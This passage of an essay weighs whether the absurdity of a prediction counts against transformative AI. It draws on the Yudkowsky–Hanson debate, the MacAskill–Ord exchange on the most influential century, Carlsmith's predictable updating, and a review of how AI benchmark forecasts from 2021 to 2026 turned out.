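Historians could also rate how absurd each sentence would have sounded at the time. If the model picked the true development 65% of the time in ordinary pairs but only 50% in absurd ones, that would suggest the writing of the period gave little help in telling which absurd-sounding predictions would come true. If it did equally well on both, people who dismissed all the absurd predictions alike were ignoring evidence they had.

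Leaks would still look like foresight, but running the same pairs through a series of models with later and later cutoffs can help catch them. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes such a series, with a version for every month from 2013 to 2024. If the probability of a true development climbs over the years before it happens, the training text may contain real signs of it. If a model with a cutoff ten years before the development already assigns it as high a probability as one with a cutoff the year after, a leak is more likely.

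Nobody appears to have run this test on developments after a model's cutoff. In the closest attempt, *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), Chen, Lian and colleagues trained a model on classical Chinese and tested it on 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones and 92 real events with a fictional act added. In one of these mixed events, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying. The model's perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per piece of text, averaged 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones.

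The model could therefore distinguish real history from false, but all the real events fell within the period its text covered. Chen and colleagues checked that the full sentences almost never appeared in that text, though parts of them did. For instance, the phrase for one general's march from Longxi appeared 40 times, while the phrase for an invented campaign against the Arabs never appeared. This makes it a test of memory, but the same method would test foresight if the real events came from after the cutoff.

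Even a successful matched-pair test couldn't show what share of all absurd predictions came true, because the tester chooses to include one false development for each true one. It could show only whether a reader of the time had any way to pick out the ones that came true.

### Before there was anything to read

Vintage models get weaker as their cutoffs move back, because less text survives. Kocur, citing a common rule of about 20 pieces of text per parameter, notes that a million words would be enough to train a model of about a hundred thousand parameters. Talkie has 130,000 times as many. A model with a cutoff of AD 200 could be trained only on the Greek, Latin, Chinese and other writing that survives from before then.

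A language model trained on old texts can't stand in for the spirit who watched the lifeless universe, or for the Believer and the Skeptic, because all text was written after life and human intelligence appeared. Some of the oldest clay tablets record barley and sheep, so even a model trained only on these would have plants, animals and people who count them in its training data.

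## The argument from past surprises to AI

Yudkowsky argues that sensible observers would have dismissed both life and human intelligence beforehand. No experiment can confirm this, but if he is right, one could conclude that people shouldn't dismiss transformative AI just because it sounds absurd or, more boldly, that it is probably coming. *Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021) defines transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Karnofsky has in mind systems that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

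The weak argument goes like this:

1. Before the first replicator, an observer would have found squirrels absurd. Before human brains had achieved anything, an observer would have found cities absurd.
2. Squirrels and cities exist.
3. So true claims about radically new things often seem absurd beforehand.
4. Transformative AI would be radically new.
5. So the feeling that it is absurd is poor evidence that it won't happen.

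The strong argument treats the same events as a track record:

1. Replicators and human brains each brought a sharp break with everything before them.
2. Each did so by searching for new designs much more effectively.
3. AI would be another, still more effective way of searching.
4. So AI will probably bring another sharp break.

Yudkowsky claimed only the weak argument for his dialogue, but it is easy to confuse it with the strong one. A juror who learns that the main witness against a defendant was drunk should ignore the testimony, but she hasn't learned that the defendant is innocent. Similarly, someone could accept every step of the weak argument and still put the probability of transformative AI at one in a thousand, if she has a reason other than its strangeness.

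### What the feeling is worth

Suppose a woman thinks a claim has a 5% chance of being true, and then notices that it strikes her as absurd. By Bayes' rule, how far she should lower her estimate depends on how often true claims strike her as absurd compared with false ones. The percentages in this table are invented.

| | Everyday claims | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that seem absurd | 90% | 90% |
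| True claims that seem absurd | 5% | 80% |
| Her credence before the feeling | 5% | 5% |
| Her credence after it | 0.3% | 4.5% |

A feeling of absurdity is excellent evidence against an everyday claim, such as a neighbour's claim that he keeps a tiger in his garage. False everyday claims seem absurd 18 times as often as true ones, so a listener who finds one absurd should divide her odds that it is true by 18. For a long-range prediction, she should divide them by only 1.125, because nearly everything about the distant future sounds absurd, whether or not it comes true.

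If she decides the feeling is worthless and ignores it, her credence returns to 5%. She has no reason to go higher, because the feeling could raise her credence only if true predictions seemed absurd more often than false ones, and nobody in the debate thinks they do.

The weak argument can seem stronger than it is to someone who has already made the mistake. A man who treated transformative AI like the tiger, and lowered his credence to 0.3%, should raise it back to 4.5%. This only reverses a reduction he should never have made, but because his credence has risen fifteenfold, he may feel that he has heard powerful evidence for AI.

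The most doubtful number in the table is the 80%. There are only two thought experiments, and both are about claims that came true. If half of true long-range predictions seem absurd, and 99% of false ones do, her credence should fall to 2.6%. Nobody knows the real percentages, because the people who graded old forecasts did not record which ones had sounded absurd.

### Counting the breaks

One objection is that the dialogue shows only that another break is possible, not that it is probable. This doesn't damage the weak argument, but the strong argument has to show that another break is likely.

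One way to estimate the chance of another break is to count past ones, but the result depends almost entirely on which events one counts. Replicators and human brains make two breaks in 13.8 billion years, or about one every 70 million centuries, so the chance of another this century would be about one in 70 million. Counting farming and industry instead, from the start of farming about 100 centuries ago, gives about 2% per century.

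People choose lists of past breaks in hindsight and tend to see recent events as more important, which could make the breaks seem to come closer together over time. This weakens the argument that the next break should come soon because the gaps have been shrinking. Adding the first complex cells and the first animals to the list would make the pattern less tidy. Life and intelligence also had to arise before anyone could ask this question, so the fact that they did provides little evidence of how readily such breaks occur.

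The strong argument is more convincing if it relies on its causal claim, that AI would search for designs more effectively than people do. The past breaks then illustrate how much a better search can change, but only evidence about AI can show whether AI will provide one.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson accepted Yudkowsky's history but distrusted the theory he built on it. In the debate, he argued that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, so people should test them where there is plenty of data before applying them to the distant future. Someone with a new theory of why restaurants fail, for example, should check that it explains the thousands that closed last year before using it to predict how people will eat in 2100. Hanson preferred the standard concepts of economics, such as growth, trade and the spread of innovations, because economists had already applied them to many cases.

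Yudkowsky replied in a comment under *Surprised by Brains* that he was shocked by how much Hanson expected these concepts to cover. Hanson seemed to treat the computer mouse, which helps people work faster, as comparable to a bigger prefrontal cortex. Economists have tested their theories only in a world where human brains stay much the same. If AI changes that, their long record of success may not show that the theories still apply. But this doesn't make Yudkowsky's abstractions reliable, and Hanson was right that they had passed few tests.

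Hanson's own forecast was bold. He roughly estimated that the number of human foragers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of about 250 with farming and about 67 with industry. Another jump of similar size would make the world economy double every three weeks to three months.

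This is probably the most careful version of the strong argument, since it gives a number instead of only saying that "something like this will happen again". It still relies on very few jumps, and Hanson thought there was a substantial chance that the series would not continue. He expected the change to spread through the whole economy and not come from one AI that left everyone else behind, but the forecast also shows that he didn't reject Yudkowsky's scenario for sounding absurd.

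Hanson's reason was that the species barrier kept the genes for better brains from reaching chimpanzees, but when one human group invented a better plough, its neighbours could copy it, which limited the first group's lead. He therefore asked what would stop other AIs from copying one AI's innovation, and why that AI wouldn't use it to trade.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI would improve mainly by rewriting the equivalent of its own brain. People can copy a neighbour's plough but can't give themselves a faster cortex. This explains why humans might fall behind, but other AIs might still copy the improvement. Another commenter suggested that AIs with different goals would have reason to hide discoveries from one another, because whichever got ahead could pursue its goals at the others' expense. Companies have a similar reason to keep secrets, yet competitors often learn them anyway.

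How far the leader in AI would get ahead of its rivals depends mainly on how quickly its improvements would leak compared with how quickly it could make new ones. If copying takes a month and the leader doubles its abilities every year, its rivals will stay close behind. If the leader doubles them every day, a month's delay will leave its rivals far behind. Past surprises don't show which case is more likely, and neither case makes transformative AI itself less probable.

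### We already have the concept

One reader of Yudkowsky's story about the first replicator pointed out that the spirit observing it had no concept of life, whereas Hanson could already describe how machine intelligence might transform the world. Hanson expected this to happen through brain emulation, in which a human brain is scanned in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. If people can already form a reasonable estimate of such a break, the reader argued, they aren't in the spirit's position and can't draw the same lesson from it.

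A computer scientist who thinks transformative AI is absurd may be basing that feeling partly on what she has learned from years of trying to make machines do things. But if so, she should be able to state at least part of that knowledge in a form other people can check, such as "every method we have tried needs far more examples than a child does", rather than only calling the idea absurd.

The concept people have may also be a poor one. A commenter under *Surprised by Brains* imagined two worms discussing the intelligent beings of the future. One worries that these beings will want all the dead leaves for themselves. The other expects them to understand the cycle from leaves to soil to plants, and so to leave it alone. The worms are right that intelligence is coming, but they know almost nothing about what it will do. The commenter suspected that arguments about AI would one day look much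 the same. So the objection helps people estimate whether there will be a break, but helps them much less to predict what would follow.

### Does being extraordinary count against a claim?

Claims about transformative AI often imply that people alive now will decide how the rest of history goes, which is a more principled reason to doubt them than their strangeness. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that this would be an extraordinary coincidence. He called one time more influential than another if someone who cares about the very long-run future would rather have extra resources spent then. Whether the present is the most influential time affects whether such people should spend their money now. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his later chapter on the question, a dollar growing at 5% a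 year becomes $17,000 in 200 years, which could do more good if the most influential time is still to come.

For a rough prior, MacAskill gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of surviving for a trillion years. That alone makes its expected length at least a million centuries, so he gave any particular century a one in a million chance of being the most influential. If only the first tenth of history is eligible, the chance is one in 100,000.

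MacAskill later corrected this calculation. If civilisation lasts *n* centuries, the prior should be 1/*n*, averaged over the possible values of *n*. If civilisation has an even chance of lasting 100 centuries or a million, its average length is about 500,000 centuries, but the average of 1/*n* is about one in 200, almost all of it from the 100-century case. He therefore limited his argument to the claim that this century is the most influential *and* that an enormous future lies ahead.

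A low prior isn't enough to make a claim suspicious. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, but people readily believe the order they see. If the cards come out in perfect order, however, they suspect that nobody shuffled the deck. MacAskill calls such a result "fishy" because another explanation, which isn't wildly improbable, would make the result likely. When someone concludes that they live at the most important time in history, the other explanation is that they have reasoned badly.

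People have often had reasons to think their own time was decisive, for example during the Reformation and the two world wars. MacAskill supposed that people at an ordinary time would have a 1% chance of seeing such evidence, and people at the decisive time would certainly see it. The evidence then multiplies the odds by 100, which raises a probability of one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. To reach one in ten, it would have to multiply the odds by about 10,000. He compared this with a medical trial that barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, which multiplies the odds by about three. After considering other evidence that the present is unusual, he settled on a credence between 0.1% and 1%, though he said these figures felt "very made-up and very unstable".

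This is much better than calling the claim absurd, because it includes a rival explanation and an estimate of that explanation's strength. But the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior.

### Ord's reply

In a comment under MacAskill's post, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the prior should favour early centuries, because some events can happen only once and would block later ones. If people go extinct in the 22nd century, nothing they might have done in the 30th can matter. The same is true if some group gains permanent control of the future and locks in its values.

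Ord illustrated this with Laplace's law of succession. Suppose an event has not happened in *n* periods, and its chance per period could have been anything from 0 to 1. The chance that it happens in the next period is then

1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century comes to one in 2,002. Ord preferred to measure history in human lives. He estimated that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century is a much larger part of history by this measure. This raised his prior to about 5%, or 2.5% with a different assumption about the unknown chance.

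MacAskill felt that the rule produced its conclusion without enough support. He pointed out that it would have the first person ever to live give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow. If only three people ever lived, their chances of being the most influential would add up to 75%, although one of them has to be the most influential. The answer also depends on whether one starts counting from the first mammals, the first humans or the first factories.

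Ord agreed that the rule shouldn't apply to strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. His main claim was that the prior should decline over time, and the exact formula was only an illustration. He also argued that MacAskill's approach proves too much. If people were about to go extinct, it would be unsurprising if this century were among the most influential. A tiny prior on the present being so influential therefore implies an almost equally tiny chance of extinction soon, which seems a strange conclusion to draw from the number of centuries.

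For one-off events, Ord has the better argument, but his numbers are no more secure than MacAskill's. His rule gives a chance of one in 2,002 or one in 20, depending on how time is measured. He also accepted that the rule fits the past badly. Measured in centuries, it gives only a one in 2,001 chance that humanity would have got this far without a decisive event. Separately, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2023) that MacAskill's definition of an influential time is ambiguous in ways that matter.

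Even if MacAskill is right, transformative AI could still arrive this century. A commenter on Karnofsky's work noted that AI might bring a revolution as large as the industrial one, and that several more such revolutions might follow before civilisation stabilised. This century would then see transformative AI without being the most important one, so believing in another industrial revolution doesn't require overcoming a prior of one in 100,000.

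### Karnofsky's burden of proof

Karnofsky thinks that when people call a claim "too wild", they usually have a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. If a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, for instance, a listener may think of the huge number of other start-ups that hoped for the same thing. Stated this way, the reaction becomes a prior, and people can discuss how much evidence would be needed to overcome it.

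He tried this with the idea that this is the most important century. If there is a 10% chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries, each century has about a one in 1,000 chance of being the one that does. His estimate for this century was 15% to 30%, so he accepted that he still had to justify a roughly hundredfold increase.

The gap is much smaller if one asks only when transformative AI will arrive. A report from Open Philanthropy, the funder that Karnofsky then co-led, estimated this from little more than how long people had been trying to build AI and how much effort they had put in. They had been trying only since about 1956, and their efforts were growing quickly, so success in the next few decades was more likely than it would have been after thousands of years of failure.

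| AI as capable as people arrives by | Prior from effort alone | Karnofsky's own estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% |
| 2100 | 20% | about two thirds |

Going from 13% to 50% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about seven, while MacAskill was asking for a factor of 10,000. The factors differ mostly because the claim that a machine will be able to do research is much less specific than the claim that ours is the most influential century in an immense future. The 13% is uncertain, and the report's range for 2060 was 3% to 25%.

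### Is every view of the future wild?

Karnofsky also argued that people who reject his view still end up with a strange one. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (Karnofsky, 2021), he suggested that AI could let people or their digital descendants start spreading through the galaxy this century. He considered a conservative who agrees that this will happen but thinks it will take 100,000 years. On a timeline of the galaxy, the gap between the two dates is less than a pixel wide. The conservative still believes she lives at the very beginning of the period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy becomes populated.

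Karnofsky thought it more than 50% likely that sceptics are right and nobody will ever spread through the galaxy. He listed many possible reasons, such as extinction or some unknown obstacle to living on other planets. But he found it strange to be nearly certain that nobody will. He also thought that the emptiness of the galaxy suggests that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would make the present situation unusual whatever happens next.

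His argument supports the weak argument about AI. If every view of the far future sounds absurd, absurdity can't help anyone choose between them. But it gives little support to his claim about this century. Someone deciding what to study or how to save for retirement cares a great deal whether AI will transform the world in 30 years or 100,000, even if the difference is tiny on the timescale of the galaxy. It also seems odd for him to call the sceptic's view wild when he thinks it more likely than not.

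### Gradual change

Some people doubt that AI will soon transform the world, but not because the idea sounds absurd. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will probably change society over decades, as electricity did. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they didn't mean that AI's effects would be small.

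"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing an AI method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people and organisations to use it. A laboratory can improve its methods quickly, but a hospital has to test a product, train its staff, change its routines and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Electric power was slow to raise productivity partly because factory owners first put electric motors where steam engines had been. They gained much more after rebuilding their factories around many small motors, which took decades.

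The weak argument doesn't count against this view, because Narayanan and Kapoor could agree that the first replicator would have seemed absurd and still point to the delays a hospital faces. Answering them requires reasons to think these delays will shrink. Perhaps AI systems will do the redesigning themselves, or new companies built around AI will replace old ones that adapt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that laws, safety tests and the need for real-world experience will still take time. The main disagreement is about how many of the slow steps AI can speed up.

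Sempere (2023) suggested in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* that AI might reach a level that would have looked like magic to earlier generations and still not be very impressive or world-changing. People might keep adapting. Someone from 1800 would find video calls astonishing, but people now use them for everyday conversations.

Economic growth provides another argument for gradual change. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, while AI of the kind Karnofsky described might make it grow by 100% a year or more. If that were about to happen, growth would probably be speeding up already. Karnofsky found this argument reasonable in 2021, and it made him especially sceptical of forecasts that such AI would arrive by 2036.

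He replied that growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and that one projection of this longer trend reached explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The steady growth of the last two centuries might be a temporary pause in that acceleration, or a sign that its causes have stopped working. He warned against relying much on the projection. A second report he cited found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

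### Predictable updating

So far, ignoring the feeling of absurdity has only returned people to their prior. There is one way that thinking about the feeling can justify a higher credence, which is to ask what one expects to believe later. Suppose you are 80% sure that you will soon see AI so capable that your credence in some claim about it will be 50%, and that otherwise your credence will be 0%. If you trust your later judgment, you should already hold

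0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 40%

If you say 5% because the claim still sounds absurd, you are waiting to be convinced by something you already expect to see.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that he and many others have made this mistake. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he applied the rule to the claim that AI with the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, which was then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". Her credence in a catastrophe will be 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her credence now should be 42%.

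But GPT-6 feels remote to her, so she may guess that even a scary smart version would leave her at only 20%. She might then agree that, if it does turn out scary smart, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her. When the time comes, she values it at $50 and regrets the deal. (The example ignores the difficulty of collecting.)

Carlsmith used the analogy of a soldier setting out for war among flags and smiling relatives. The soldier would have said beforehand that the trenches would be unpleasant, but some part of him didn't expect them. Carlsmith had once published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070, along with a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these implied that if he were faced with such AI, he would be about 92% sure that things would be fine. On reflection, he expected to be much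 more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of catastrophe.

The rule also limits how often large changes of mind should happen. People should see at most a one in *x* chance that their credence will ever reach *x* times its current level. Someone at 1% should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. Carlsmith mentioned the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that credence should see at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%. The rule applies equally to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of a catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

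A person's current credence should equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by probability, but they can still predict which way it will probably move. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. A mile downstream, you will see a sign if there is no waterfall. You probably won't see one, and your credence in dying will then rise to 10%. The 20% chance that it will fall to zero balances this predictable increase. Likewise, someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely but probably safe can expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches.

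The rule also assumes that your later self will judge better. A woman who is afraid of flying knows that once she is on the plane, she will think a crash much more likely. She shouldn't raise her estimate now, because her later fear won't reflect any new evidence. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more about AI, since he will have seen more of it by then. But people may also stop finding a technology frightening just because they have got used to it.

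Someone who thinks transformative AI is absurd can therefore accept predictable updating without changing her mind. If she sees only a 2% chance of meeting a system that would raise her probability of transformative AI to 50%, and her probability would otherwise drop to zero, she can consistently hold a probability of 1% today. But she has to defend the 2%, and she can't do that by saying such a system sounds absurd.

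## Where AI forecasts were too low and where they were too high

Since 2021, forecasters have written down many probabilities that a certain AI system would exist by a certain date, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. Most of the forecasts are about benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI models.

### Too low

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley had forecasters on the website Hypermind predict the best score on MATH, a benchmark of problems from mathematics competitions. They expected 12.7% by the following summer, but the best score was 50.3%, according to Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*. The website may have contributed to the error. One participant recalled that it limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, which would have kept them from assigning much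 probability to high scores. He also recalled that it displayed current scores, and he suspected that this led uninformed forecasters to predict lower scores.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for the summer of 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, fell at the 66th. Both were close to the middle of his distributions, though two forecasts made a year ahead are only weak evidence of forecasting skill.

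The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on the questions' subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants assigned to what later happened on four AI questions. The surprisals in this table are calculated from those probabilities.

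| Outcome | Experts | Surprisal | Superforecasters | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 2.2 bits | 9.3% | 3.4 bits |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 2.0 bits | 7.2% | 3.8 bits |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 1.2 bits | 20.1% | 2.3 bits |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |

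The superforecasters' total was 15 bits and the experts' was nine. Answering 50% to all four questions would have given a total of four. So on these questions both groups did worse than maximum entropy, as Yudkowsky claimed of people who call future inventions absurd. But all four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, so they are more like one or two surprises than four. Many of the tournament's other questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and 50% would have been a terrible answer to those.

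The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics competition for school students. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI said it had tested an experimental model under the contestants' rules, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or the internet, and had used only general-purpose techniques.

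The timing of Google's Minerva model is a simpler explanation for the superforecasters' low forecasts on MATH. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50% at around the time they were forecasting. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to predict this jump, while some experts may have heard about it in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but not by enough.

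More recent forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel of experts how well AI would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The question counts the best score on any set, so the 2026 answer must be at least 33%.

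A reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 hard problems. When the experts made their forecasts, each of the top four models had solved one of these problems. The median forecast of 13% meant that the best model would soon solve two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to nearly 60%. The experts' forecasts were too low for this set of problems, but they may have misjudged the ability of AI by much less than 19 points.

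### A survey that missed in both directions

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The last column of this table is the actual change divided by the predicted change, so a number above 1 means the forecast was too low.

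| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result | Actual change ÷ predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
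| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

Three of the starting values include results from o3, a model OpenAI announced soon after the survey opened. The last column is only a rough guide, because some respondents had seen only the older figures. Someone who thought the FrontierMath score was 2% and predicted 40% was forecasting a much larger gain than someone who made the same prediction knowing it was already 24%.

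Epoch AI read the reasons some respondents gave for their forecasts. On Cybench, people tended to note that the benchmark was hard but did not extend its trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts unwelcome attention. Someone could expect this and still think that the models would become excellent at hacking.

Many people forecast revenue by extending a trend of doubling or tripling every year. But the survey's starting figure was out of date, since the true rate at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Even tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold. People whose forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high also had sensible reasons. They argued that companies were competing hard on it and that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range.

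Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from "medium" to "high", and it did. Forecasters had correctly doubted that a model would invent a new kind of threat, but they underestimated models' ability to give useful help to people with only basic training, which also counted as "high" under OpenAI's definition.

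Half of these respondents expected that by 2030, machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI thinks the respondents were probably more bullish about AI's near future than almost anyone else, yet they still underestimated revenue by about half.

### Too high

Some famous forecasts about AI were much too high. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985, machines still could not drive a taxi or tidy a kitchen. A reader who dismissed the forecast because it sounded absurd would have been right, even if they knew nothing about computers.

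In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research led to modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton was thinking mainly about reading scans, but radiologists also decide which scans to take, discuss the results with other doctors and carry out procedures, so even someone who correctly predicted how well AI would read scans could be badly wrong about whether hospitals would still need radiologists.

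*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over more and more of AI research until it changes the world within a few years. They later graded their predictions for 2025 and found that real progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they then raised to about 75%. At 65%, a development predicted to take twelve months takes about eighteen, and at 75% it takes sixteen. This error is fairly small for such a bold scenario, but it covers only the early predictions, and the most dramatic ones were for later years. The scenario also wasn't every author's best guess. According to Epoch AI, co-author Eli Lifland has given a median date of around 2031 for artificial general intelligence.

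Forecasters who underestimate AI can overestimate other technologies. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The median expert also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. So their better results on AI may not mean that they understood it better. Across all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

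A forecast can move later without having been wrong. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. The question asks when a single system will pass several tests, including a conversation test and an old video game, and it has not resolved. Some delay is to be expected as time passes. A man at a bus stop may believe that buses come at random, with an even chance of one in the next ten minutes. If none comes in that time, he should give the same chance to the next ten minutes, which moves his median arrival time ten minutes later. A forecaster who thinks about a breakthrough in the same way should move her median a year later for every year without one. Only a larger shift would mean that she had learned something discouraging.

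### The debaters of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky rarely gave numbers, but they disagreed about many things that later became clearer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written about fifteen years after the debate began, goes through these disagreements. For each, the writer asks who would have been more surprised by later events, someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky.

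| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better, according to the retrospective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become more alike | Hanson |
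| Will an improvement in one AI project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Are clever algorithms much more important than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge that people have built up? | Not much | Yes | Unclear |

Hanson's forecasts have held up slightly better than Yudkowsky's, most clearly on computing power. Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. Progress after 2012 instead came largely from training neural networks on far more powerful hardware. This fits quite well with Hanson's claim that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously. But he was badly wrong about Cyc, which he praised for its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration".

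Commenters disputed some of the verdicts. Two thought Yudkowsky had been right about sharing, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch and two language models can't simply pass their knowledge to each other. One of the two favored Hanson on the question about human knowledge, since language models learn by imitating people. He also thought Yudkowsky had a clear advantage on very general designs and on AI arriving soon, and Hanson on large investments and on big projects that sell their products to the world.

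Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that AI based on deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued in his debate with Hanson. He thinks this error favours his side. In his view, Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many narrow subjects, while he expected more general designs, and GPT-3 turned out to be simpler and more general than even he had argued. The retrospective looked for this argument in the debate and did not find it stated clearly.

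Yudkowsky may have been less surprised by general systems than Hanson was, and may also remember his old position as closer to the outcome than it was. In Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment, students misremembered their forecasts of Nixon's visits after a few weeks, and Yudkowsky was recalling arguments from thirteen years earlier. His main disagreement with Hanson, over whether one AI could suddenly overtake everyone else, remains unresolved.

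### AI models as forecasters

In one study, AI models expected scientific advances to come later than they did. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, collected 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and tested six models, scoring each on advances that came after its training text ended. In one kind of question, they described an advance and asked the models when it would happen.

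| Model | Training text ends | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | December 2023 | 4 months too late |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 6.5 months too late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 10 months too late |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 12 months too late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 13 months too late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 26 months too late |

For example, GPT-5.4 predicted that a finding about opioid painkillers in mice would be published in November 2029, reasoning that it was a specific and complex breakthrough. Scientists published it in December 2025. In another test, the models were given the best score on a version of OSWorld as of April 2026, which was 79.6%, and had to predict when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83% in May, earlier than any of them predicted.

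Much of this lateness could come from how the researchers chose the questions. They asked for dates only for advances that had already happened, which left out any advance correctly forecast to take longer. For example, if 100 possible advances each had a random wait averaging five years, a perfect forecaster would give each one a median wait of about three and a half years. After two years, about 33 would have happened, with an average wait of only eleven months. Her forecasts for those 33 would look two and a half years too late on average, even though she had made no mistake.

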